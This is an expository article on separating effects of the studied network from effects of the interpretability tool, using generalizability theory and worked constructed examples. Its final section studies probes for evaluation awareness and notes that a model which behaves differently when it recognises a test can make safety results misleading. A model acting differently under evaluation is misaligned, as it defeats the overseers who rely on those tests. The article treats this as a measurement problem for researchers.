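# Separating properties of the studied model from properties of the interpretability tool

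## What does an interpretability score measure?

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer combines numbers using weights set during training, and the intermediate results are called activations. The weights and activations are long lists of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them directly. Researchers therefore build tools that turn them into something readable, such as a heatmap, a list of concepts, a diagram of interacting parts or a sentence in English. They grade the tool's output to find out how good it is, and this grade is an interpretability score.

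Researchers use interpretability scores to argue that one network is easier to understand than another, or that one tool works better than another. Both arguments are harder to make than they look, because each score depends on the network, the tool and the grading procedure.

A saliency map is one of the simplest interpretability tools. For an image classifier, it shows the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score for "dog", for example, would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map's bright pixels are often scattered over the whole picture, including the background, instead of concentrated on the dog. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced a way to clean up such maps, noted that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision or may reflect meaningless local fluctuations in the gradient, and the map looks the same in either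 case. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the network or limits of the method.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the label and barely changed the accuracy of the trained network. The network's saliency maps were still consistently nonzero on the patch across the test images. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, but added that the noise may not all come from irrelevant features.

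How much this proves depends on how one reads the map. A nonzero gradient on the patch correctly shows that changing those pixels slightly would change the network's class score. It is wrong only if read as showing which pixels matter for telling dogs from ships. The explanation that Kim and colleagues favor also involves both the network and the tool. The network does not filter out irrelevant features between layers, and the gradient reflects whatever gets through. One can clean the map by changing the tool, as they did with a method that drops weak contributions layer by layer, or by changing the network, since earlier work had found much cleaner maps in networks trained on images altered to fool them.

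## From network to score

An interpretability score is the result of four steps, and people make choices at each one. The network produces activations, the tool turns them into an output, an evaluation procedure grades the output, and some form of averaging turns the grades into the score.

The network is the product of one training run, with a particular architecture, training set and random seed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that two networks can give equal outputs on every input while differing internally, and that some attribution methods then explain them differently. Next, the researcher picks a layer, a position in the text and a set of inputs from which to collect activations, and these choices affect the findings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "refusal" feature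 that researchers found using chat-formatted text, and that did not carry over when the same network read ordinary web text.

An interpretability score depends partly on assumptions built into the tool. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five that attribution methods make, often without stating them: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which neighboring inputs count as local, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They argue that no method is free of such assumptions. Different assumptions give different answers, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A step meant to reduce noise can also add some. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many randomly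 perturbed copies of an image, and some of the copies contain pixel values outside the permitted range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) separates the noise this causes from the noise already in the gradient, and puts its share as high as 12.62%.

The choices made in grading are the easiest to overlook. A common test for attribution maps, Deletion, replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and measures how fast the class score falls. Whoever runs the test has to choose what to replace them with. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) graded more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, using the same ResNet50 image classifier throughout and varying only the replacement, such as zeros, the mean color, random noise or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They also proved that this happens in a linear model, whose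 workings are fully known. There, a group of methods that includes Integrated Gradients gets the best possible Deletion score when pixels are replaced with zeros, but plain saliency and SmoothGrad get it when uniform noise is added instead.

The same dependence appears when the tool's output is a sentence. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) writes the score of a description as a function of the network, the test inputs and the text of the description. Published papers use different functions, often with no theoretical justification. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) therefore sets out the principle that researchers should always report a metric's value with the network, the kind of data and the assumptions behind it.

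## The main families of tools

*Attribution methods*, such as saliency maps and Integrated Gradients, score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Integrated Gradients, developed by Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one. Attribution methods indicate which parts of the input matter but not how the network processes them.

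A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at one layer. The usual score is accuracy. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that high accuracy does not mean that the network uses the property.

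A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called its dictionary. Each direction, together with its activation, is a latent. In the standard form, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents' activations, so that only a few are active at once. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers show a language model the passages where the latent is most active and ask for a description. An *automated interpretability score* measures how well that description predicts when the latent is active. The score therefore depends on up to three trained networks, only one of which is the network under study.

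*Circuit discovery* looks for the subset of a network's components and connections that produces one behavior. The basic operation is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with its value on another input, and measuring how the output changes. One well-known procedure, ACDC, works backward from the output and prunes every connection whose replacement changes the result by less than a threshold the researcher sets. This threshold partly determines the circuit's size. The scores measure whether the circuit alone reproduces the behavior and whether the behavior degrades without it.

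The newest family *describes activations in words*. An activation oracle, the subject of *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them, and answers in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the natural language autoencoder, which has two parts. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Nobody knows what an activation "really" encodes, so a description can't be checked against a known correct answer. Anthropic's public explainer, *natural language autoencoders*, gives this as the reason for grading a description by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it.

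## A score as a sum

Suppose several tools each produce a score for several networks. Statisticians have a standard way to write such a table of numbers. For network *n* and tool *t*,

score(*n*, *t*) = overall mean + network effect(*n*) + tool effect(*t*) + interaction(*n*, *t*) + remainder

The overall mean is the average of all the scores. The network effect is how far a network's average across all tools is above or below that mean. The tool effect is how far a tool's average across all networks is above or below it. The interaction is the part of the score that is specific to a network-tool pair and not explained by adding the two effects. The remainder is the part that would change if the measurement were repeated with a different sample of prompts or a different random seed.

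An interpretability score would be easier to interpret if the tool and the network affected it independently. *SmoothGrad* contains something close to this case. Averaging over perturbed images changes the tool, while adding noise to the images during training changes the network. Each sharpens the maps. Doing both gave the sharpest maps, and the two effects seemed to add up. The comparison was visual, so it doesn't measure the size of either effect.

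With an interaction, matters are different. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Network's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Network B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Tool's average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Network A has the higher interpretability score under tool 1, and network B has the higher score under tool 2. The two networks have equal averages, so the network effect is zero for both. Tool 1 has an effect of +0.05 and tool 2 of −0.05. Adding the mean and the effects predicts 0.70 for network A under tool 1, but the actual score is 0.80, which leaves an interaction of +0.10. The other three scores are also 0.10 above or below their predictions. A researcher who used only tool 1 would report a clear difference between the networks and couldn't detect the error from that data.

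(With one score per cell, the 0.10 could also be remainder. Telling the two apart takes repeated scores for the same pairing, and estimating how much of the total variance each term accounts for takes a design with enough networks and tools.)

An interpretability tool's score can depend on an interaction between the tool and the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the input matters. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Saliency, which uses that gradient, therefore gives the input no credit, while Integrated Gradients gives it the full 1. On a network that computes f(x) = x/2, the output also rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient is 1/2 everywhere, so both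 methods credit the input. Saliency's accuracy therefore depends on whether the network is flat around the input being explained.

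## Which network, or which tool?

When the question is "Which network is more interpretable?", the network is the object of measurement, meaning what the score is meant to describe. The tool is then a facet, a condition of measurement that could have been chosen differently, like the prompts or the random seed. When the question is "Which tool is better?", the tool is the object of measurement and the network is a facet. Lee and colleagues ask the first question when they propose interpretation as a form of model evaluation, while Picard and colleagues held the network fixed and asked the second.

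When two networks are scored with the same tool, subtracting one score from the other cancels the overall mean and the tool effect. The result is the difference in network effects, plus the difference in interactions, plus noise. Using one tool for both networks therefore removes the tool's general tendency to score high or low, but not its tendency to score one network too high relative to the other. Only averaging over several tools reduces that bias. When two tools are compared on one network, the network effect cancels but the interactions remain, and averaging over several networks reduces them. The interactions show which tool suits which network, but they are a source of error in a general ranking.

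The worst design changes the network and the tool at once. In the invented table, network A scores 0.80 with tool 1 and network B scores 0.70 with tool 2, so A appears to lead. But the network effects are both zero and the two interactions, +0.10 each, cancel, so the whole lead comes from the change of tool. The change of tool is a confound, meaning a second difference between the conditions that could explain the result. This confound can be hard to avoid because many tools have to be fitted to the network they read. Probes and SAEs learn from its activations. In natural language autoencoders, the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start out as copies of the network under study. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated these autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the descriptions for Opus scored higher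 than those for Haiku, the reason could be that Opus's activations are easier to describe, or that a copy of Opus is better at describing activations.

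## Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it repeats with new prompts, another seed, or another rater, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the usual kinds of evidence for validity. The test should cover all of what it is meant to measure, not only the easy part. The score should agree with an outside criterion, correlate with related measures, and not correlate with unrelated ones.

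Barez and colleagues evaluate a tool's stability separately from its causal validity. They define stability as agreement between the tool's results across seeds, settings and paraphrases of the input. Their test of causal validity is to intervene on the components the tool has picked out and check whether the behavior depends on those components specifically. For attribution scores, they also propose correlating the importance the method assigns to each component with the measured effect of intervening on it, as an external check.

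A score can be stable without being a sound measure of faithfulness. Insertion, the companion test to Deletion, starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map should make the class score rise quickly. Picard and colleagues ran it with 11 replacements on 14,000 explanations, and the ranking of methods held much steadier than under Deletion. But about 80% of the Insertion score built up while the images were still far from the network's normal inputs, and the methods that scored best were those that brought the images closer to those inputs in the fewest steps. By their account, this explains the stable ranking and has little to do with how faithful the maps are.

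More data does not always remove disagreement. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) notes that in scientific measurement, systematic disagreement between acceptable procedures counts as evidence that the measurement has failed. The Deletion rankings look like a case of this. More images would make each ranking more precise without bringing the rankings closer together.

A score can also be consistent across runs because of the tool rather than the model being studied. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the first natural language autoencoders were unstable in training, so their developers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the writing style it had learned. Descriptions from such a tool may well be similar from run to run, partly because they share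 the style of those summaries. Barez and colleagues report a more serious failure in tools of this family: a verbalizer can infer the network's input text from the activation, then infer a plausible explanation from that text. It would score well every time while revealing little about what the network had computed. Repeating the measurement cannot expose this failure, but running the tool on a null network, one from which the learned computation has been removed, sometimes can.

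## How is a score's variance divided between the network and the tool?

Once a score is written as a sum of effects, finding out which effects are large requires a table of scores from several networks and several tools, and a method for dividing up the variation in it. Educational researchers developed such a method, called generalizability theory, for exams, where a student's mark depends on the student, the question and the marker. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the first comprehensive treatment, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972. Shavelson and Webb followed with a primer in 1991 and Robert Brennan with a longer textbook in 2001.

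The older classical test theory treats a mark as a true score plus one random error. Generalizability theory splits the error by source. Brennan's introductory module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) works through an invented writing test in which people write essays on several prompts and several raters mark every essay. The variance of the marks, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, splits into seven parts called variance components. Differences between people contribute 0.25, differences in prompt difficulty 0.06, and differences in rater strictness 0.02. Another 0.15 comes from different people doing well on different prompts, and 0.04 from raters ranking the same people differently. The component for raters being stricter on some prompts than on others is zero, and the remaining 0.12 covers everything else.

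People therefore account for only 39% of the variance of a single mark. Their results vary much more with the prompt than with the rater, so adding prompts improves the reliability of the marks faster than adding raters does. Brennan separates this reasoning into two stages. A G study (for "generalizability") estimates the variance components, and a D study (for "decision") uses them to calculate how reliable another design would be without running it.

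Interpretability scores fit the same layout, with networks in place of people, tools in place of prompts and random seeds in place of raters.

### Crossed or nested, random or fixed

In a crossed design, the researcher runs every tool on every network. In a nested design, each network has its own tools. The same experiment can be both, depending on what counts as the tool. An SAE trained on network A's activations usually doesn't work on network B, so trained SAEs are nested within networks. But a researcher can apply one training recipe, with the same architecture, dictionary size and sparsity penalty, to both networks, so recipes are crossed with networks. If the recipe counts as the tool, the researcher can estimate a recipe-by-network interaction, and differences between SAEs that differ only in their seed count as residual variance.

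A facet is also either fixed or random. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* gives the example of test items, which are fixed if one is interested in those particular items and random if they are a sample representing a much larger collection.

This choice can change the result a great deal even when the data stay the same. With three prompts and two raters, Brennan's writing test has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 if the prompts are random and 0.88 if they are fixed. The coefficient is the expected share of observed differences between people that would persist under other prompts and raters. Fixing the prompts raises it because the person-by-prompt component no longer counts as error. If the test is only about these three prompts, being good at them is part of what it measures. However, the investigator can then no longer infer how people would do on different prompts.

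The random model fits interpretability tools awkwardly because nobody draws them at random from all possible tools. For example, the three SAE recipes in a study may all come from the same laboratory. Brennan addressed the same problem with raters by saying that investigators must define for themselves which raters would be acceptable, and that readers who would accept different raters may find the results of little interest. The same applies to tools. A researcher who reports that "network A is more interpretable" without naming a tool has implicitly treated the tool as random, and should tell the reader which other tools the claim covers.

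### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists use the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", from a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark, for treating a sample as if it were the whole population. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two possible titles for one imaginary brain-imaging paper. In one title, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Researchers want to make the claim about nouns and verbs, but an analysis that checks only whether the difference holds across participants supports at most the claim about the six words.

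Words have quirks, just as participants do. Every response to "chair" is affected by that word's quirks, so a hundred responses to it are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence about nouns. Clark proposed test statistics that allow for variation across both participants and words, and psycholinguists later moved to statistical models that estimate both kinds of variation at once, as Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recount in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*) found that tests allowing for only one kind could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that Clark's statistics were overly cautious when words differed little.

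Adding participants without adding stimuli makes the fallacy worse. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with different numbers of participants and stimuli, and compared the standard analysis with one that treats stimuli as a sample. With moderate variation between stimuli, the corrected analysis reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17% for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. A researcher who runs one interpretability tool on thousands of prompts is much like an experimenter with many participants and few stimuli. The error bar becomes very small, but it applies only to that tool.

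Accounting for some tools giving higher scores overall doesn't solve the problem either. Barr and colleagues showed that a statistical model can have extremely high false-positive rates if it lets participants or words differ in their overall level but not in how they respond to the experimental condition. In a comparison between networks, the difference in response is the network-tool interaction. An analysis that omits this interaction will treat it as noise that more prompts can average away.

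### A constructed example

The following scores are a constructed example, not data from any study. Three networks each have a score under three tools:

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 | Network's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 74 | 60 | 58 | 64 |
| Network B | 62 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Network C | 62 | 60 | 46 | 56 |
| Tool's average | 66 | 60 | 54 | 60 |

Each entry is the mean of two runs with different seeds, one scoring a point above the mean and the other a point below. For example, network A's two scores under tool 1 are 73 and 75.

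Scores vary little between seeds. None of the three tools gives the full order that the average scores suggest, which is A, then B, then C. With tool 1, A scores highest, and B and C score the same. With tool 2, all three score the same. With tool 3, A and B score the same, and C scores lowest.

Calculating the variance components starts with a mean square for each source of variation. The three network averages have a variance of 16 (variances here divide by the number of values minus one), and multiplying this by the six scores behind each average gives a mean square of 96. The tool averages have a variance of 36, which gives 216. The interaction mean square uses the difference between each entry and the value predicted by adding the network and tool effects. These differences are all 4, −4 or 0, and their squares add up to 96. Multiplying by two seeds and dividing by four degrees of freedom,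 the number of differences that are free to vary once the averages are known, gives 48. The remainder's mean square is 2, the variance of the two seeds in each pairing.

Network averages would vary somewhat even if the networks were equivalent, because each average includes some interaction and noise. The mean square for networks therefore reflects interaction and noise as well as any differences between the networks. The expected mean squares show how much each component contributes. Let *N*, *T* and *S* be the numbers of networks, tools and seeds per pairing, and let V(n), V(t), V(nt) and V(e) be the variance components for networks, tools, interaction and remainder.

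| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 2 | 96 | V(e) + *S*·V(nt) + *T*·*S*·V(n) |
| Tools | 2 | 216 | V(e) + *S*·V(nt) + *N*·*S*·V(t) |
| Interaction | 4 | 48 | V(e) + *S*·V(nt) |
| Remainder | 9 | 2 | V(e) |

Working from the bottom row upward gives each component by subtraction:

- V(e) = 2
- V(nt) = (48 − 2) / 2 = 23
- V(t) = (216 − 48) / 6 = 28
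- V(n) = (96 − 48) / 6 = 8

The total variance of a single score is 61. The network accounts for 13% of it, the tool for 46%, the interaction between the two for 38% and the remainder for 3%.

These formulas assume that each pairing has its own seeds. If the researcher runs the same seeds on every pairing, and a seed has the same meaning throughout (it might select the same sample of prompts each time), then seeds are a third crossed factor, like the raters in Brennan's test. There are then seven components, with these expected mean squares:

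| Source | Expected mean square |
|---|---|
| Networks | V(nts) + *T*·V(ns) + *S*·V(nt) + *T*·*S*·V(n) |
| Tools | V(nts) + *N*·V(ts) + *S*·V(nt) + *N*·*S*·V(t) |
| Seeds | V(nts) + *N*·V(ts) + *T*·V(ns) + *N*·*T*·V(s) |
| Network × tool | V(nts) + *S*·V(nt) |
| Network × seed | V(nts) + *T*·V(ns) |
| Tool × seed | V(nts) + *N*·V(ts) |
| Network × tool × seed | V(nts) |

The network component is now the mean square for networks, minus the mean squares for network × tool and network × seed, plus the mean square for network × tool × seed, all divided by *T*·*S*. Adding the last term corrects for subtracting V(nts) twice.

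V(nts) still mixes the three-way interaction with noise, because there is only one score for each combination. Designs with more factors have the same limitation for their highest-order interaction. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned. They divided the error among language models, prompts, rating tasks and transcripts, and merged the four-way interaction with the noise. The choice of language model or prompt could reliably account for only 15% of the error.

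### Ranking networks and reporting levels

Variance shares describe a single score. Researchers usually average over several tools or seeds, and want to know how far to trust the average. If the aim is to rank networks, the generalizability coefficient is

ranking coefficient = V(n) / [V(n) + V(nt)/*T* + V(e)/(*T*·*S*)]

The tool component is absent because it cancels in comparisons between networks. The interaction component remains, but it is divided only by *T*, so adding seeds can't reduce it.

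Sometimes the level of the score matters too, for example when a developer wants to know whether a network passes a threshold of 70, or compares it with a network that another group scored with another tool. A tool's general tendency to score high or low is then an error like any other, and the coefficient, which Brennan calls the index of dependability, is stricter:

absolute coefficient = V(n) / [V(n) + V(t)/*T* + V(nt)/*T* + V(e)/(*T*·*S*)]

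For the constructed example, the two formulas give:

| Tools | Seeds per pairing | Ranking coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A coefficient of 0.24 means that the networks' scores under one randomly chosen tool should have a correlation of roughly 0.24 with their scores under another. Using ten runs per network raises the coefficient to 0.26 if the runs are ten seeds of one tool, and to 0.76 if they are one seed of each of ten tools.

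A researcher who used only one tool could not separate the network's variance from the interaction between network and tool. The interaction would count as part of what the score measures, and the ranking coefficient for one seed would be (8 + 23) / (8 + 23 + 2), or 0.94. Rerunning the experiment with new seeds would give almost the same scores each time. Both 0.94 and 0.24 are correct, but only 0.24 is relevant to the claim that one network is more interpretable than another in general.

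If the tool is the object of measurement, the same components give a coefficient of 28 / (28 + 23 + 2), or 0.53, for ranking the three tools on a single network. Tools are easier to rank than networks in this example only because they differ more, as the interaction component is 23 in both cases.

Many papers report an intraclass correlation, or ICC, instead. It is a ratio of the same kind: the variance between the things being measured, divided by that variance plus error. It comes in many versions, ten of which *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists, so "the ICC was 0.8" means little on its own. The main distinction is the one already drawn here. An ICC for consistency leaves out general differences between raters, like the ranking coefficient, and an ICC for agreement includes them, like the absolute coefficient. *Intraclass correlation* gives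 the agreement version for a single rating in terms of mean squares. With networks as the subjects and tools as the raters, it is

ICC(A,1) = (MS networks − MS error) / [MS networks + (*T* − 1)·MS error + (*T*/*N*)·(MS tools − MS error)]

For the nine entries of the constructed table, the mean squares are 48 for networks, 108 for tools and 24 for error, so the formula gives 24/180, or 0.13. The consistency version drops the last term of the denominator and gives 24/96, or 0.25. This is slightly above 0.24 because each entry is already an average over two seeds.

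With one score per pairing of network and tool, the error term in these ICCs includes the interaction between the two, so *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* leaves the interaction out of its model. A low ICC may come from noisy measurement, which more seeds would fix, or from differences between networks that change with the tool.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

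Subtracting mean squares works well when every pairing has the same number of scores. Real tables often have gaps because some tools don't run on some networks. In those cases, researchers commonly estimate the components by restricted maximum likelihood (REML).

Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the variance components as the values that make the observed scores most probable. It tends to underestimate them because it measures variation around averages fitted to the same scores. For example, network A scored 73 and 75 under tool 1. Each score is one point from their average, so ordinary maximum likelihood estimates a variance of 1. But the average of two scores always lies exactly between them, so it is closer to them on the whole than the true mean would be.

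REML avoids this by using only differences that do not depend on the average. The two scores differ by 2, so their squared difference is 4. The squared difference between two independent scores is on average twice their variance, so the estimated variance is 2, which matches the remainder in the constructed example. REML does the same for the whole table at once. When the table has no gaps and no estimate is negative, REML gives the same components as the mean squares, here 8, 28, 23 and 2.

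### Limits of variance shares

With three networks, the network component is estimated from three averages, which gives it two degrees of freedom. In the constructed example, the mean square for networks is twice the one for the interaction. If the effects are normally distributed, a ratio at least that large would occur in a quarter of such experiments even if the networks did not differ. The 95% confidence interval for the ranking coefficient with three tools and two seeds runs from 0 to 0.99. The estimate that the network accounts for 13% of the variance is therefore very uncertain. More seeds would barely improve it, but more networks would, which is one reason the number of networks matters in designing a benchmark.

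Small designs can also produce negative variance estimates, which are impossible as true values. If the mean square for networks had been 30 instead of 96, the estimated network component would have been (30 − 48) / 6 = −3. Researchers usually replace such a value with zero. In a design of this size, with networks that don't truly differ, 56% of the estimates would be negative. Replacing those with zero while keeping the positive ones makes the average estimate too high. Noël (2026) applies generalizability theory to SAEs in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* and points out that replacing a negative interaction estimate with zero lowers the ranking coefficient. Noël also interprets a reported zero as "not distinguishable from zero", not as proof that there is no interaction.

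The shares also depend on which networks and tools the researcher included. In the constructed example, removing tool 3 lowers the network's share from 13% to exactly 0%, while removing tool 2 instead raises it to 21%. Adding a very unusual network would typically raise the network's share, and adding a badly broken tool would raise the tool's. No single percentage therefore describes how much interpretability scores depend on the network in general, and a careful study presents its percentages as specific to its own networks and tools. For example, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), also by Noël, calls the size of one component "a property of this design".

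A large network share does not prove that the tools measure interpretability, because a bias common to all the tools also counts as a difference between networks. For example, every tool might give higher scores to networks with larger activations. Hardy and Kim found something similar when they used language models to rate lessons. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with those of human experts, and their shared judgments often conflicted with how much the students learned. Adding more raters with the same bias would have raised the agreement without making the ratings a better measure of student learning.

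If each network is studied with its own tools, no later analysis can separate the tool component from the interaction. Brennan calls such components "completely confounded". If each network in the constructed example had come with its own three tools, the tool component of 28 and the interaction of 23 would have merged into a single component of 51. The ranking coefficient for one tool and one seed would have dropped to 0.13, the same as the absolute coefficient, because no tool would be common to all networks and cancel out. A crossed study can be used to calculate what a nested study would have found, but a nested study can't be used to calculate the results of a crossed one.

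The nesting of token positions within SAEs is sometimes easy to miss. To measure how much a latent matters, researchers commonly ablate it at the token where it is most active. Noël did this for the same latents in six SAEs, so the choice of tokens depended on the SAE. Only 49 of the 5,436 combinations of latent and token position were common to all six. That was too few to separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the position, so Noël had to measure everything again at shared positions.

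## How much of a probe's score comes from the network?

Noël estimated variance components for a probe whose score other researchers had already compared across networks. Those researchers use it to detect evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its results on safety tests may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Asking the model whether it recognizes a test can reveal the test, so researchers check its activations for the distinction.

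In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied the usual method to Llama-3.3-70B, a network with 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt asks the network whether it is aware that it is being evaluated and offers the answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". They ran each prompt once with each answer filled in, then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over about 200 such questions to get one direction per layer. They then took a public set of 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment", measured how far each prompt's activations lie along the direction, and calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a random testing prompt lies further along the direction than a random deployment prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

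Two later studies compared networks by the AUROC at each network's best layer, or by how far that AUROC was from 0.5. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 networks with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that the score rises with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 networks and found that the score did not rise steadily with size within the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and sometimes fell.

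Both studies attribute the score to the network, but the score also depends on the prompts used to find the direction. Nguyen and colleagues tried six sets of contrasting prompts on a single network, and the best AUROC for each set ranged from 0.642 to 0.829.

### Thirty-six pairs of framings

Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. The task text was the same in every framing, so only the framings can explain differences between the directions. The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 networks with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

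All three rows in the table below use the same test framing, which describes a trial that human supervisors watch. Only the ordinary-use framing changes. The scores are distances from 0.5 at the best layer.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
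| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with size using the first framing, but that it shrinks using the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation with size (on a logarithmic scale) ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

The directions differed as well as the scores. Noël measured this on ten networks from four families, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Directions built from the same framings but separate halves of the items had a similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different framings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part that all the framings share, and nearly all the rest to the particular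 test framing or ordinary-use framing.

### The network's share of the variance

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 networks accounted for 0.8% of the variance in a single score. The ranking coefficient for one pair of framings and one block of items was 0.018, so the networks' ranking under one pair of framings is almost no help in predicting their ranking under another.

Collecting more items would not raise the coefficient much, because the interaction between network and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between network and items. The coefficient reaches only 0.021 with one pair of framings and unlimited items, but approaches 0.541 with unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of items. The remaining error then comes mostly from the items, so a study that already used many framings would also benefit from more items.

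The disagreement between framings is visible without fitting any model. Kendall's W measures how well a set of rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.066 for the 36 rankings of the four networks. In simulated studies of the same size where the networks differed, the median W was 0.740.

The number of framings a study would need depends on how much the networks differ. About nine pairs would be enough to reach Noël's target coefficient of 0.80, a conventional standard, if the true differences between networks were as large as the published scores suggest. But the four networks' published scores span 0.102, while their averages over Noël's framings span only 0.023. Another estimate, which treats the two kinds of framing as separate facets, is 56 different test framings. The same method gives a coefficient of 0.257 for the average over all 36 pairs, because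 they contain just six framings of each kind. Treating the pairs as 36 independent prompts would more than double this coefficient.

### Choices that nobody wrote down

To repeat a published analysis, Noël had to guess which layers to search for the best one, whether to leave out the marker at the start of the text, whether to shorten long prompts, and which characters mark a new line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published description, and added them to the design as another facet. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component and roughly ten times the network's share.

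Some of these choices change how the networks rank as well as the general level of their scores. The ranking coefficient was 0.526 when Noël held the version fixed and 0.041 when the result had to hold across versions.

The blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* describes how two published studies prompted the network differently. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the network to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment when they built the direction, but not when they scored it. Chaudhary and colleagues gave the instruction both times. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* tests all four combinations on Gemma 3 networks. Adding the instruction while building the direction lowered the 1-billion-parameter network's score and substantially raised the 4-billion-parameter network's score. It also moved the larger network's best layer from the first to one near the end. Chaudhary and colleagues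 found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight network from OpenAI, scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

### A direction without content

A score of 0.2 above chance may not be evidence of anything if a researcher searched every layer and reported the best, because chance is then the wrong comparison. Noël therefore measured what a meaningless direction scores under the same procedure, adapting Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes.

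The control uses the same questions as Manek, each appearing once with answer A and once with answer B. The usual method subtracts the "deployment" activations from the "test" activations for each question and averages the differences. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference before averaging. The resulting direction comes from the same network and words but no longer points consistently from deployment to test. Noël repeated this 200 times to find the average score and its spread.

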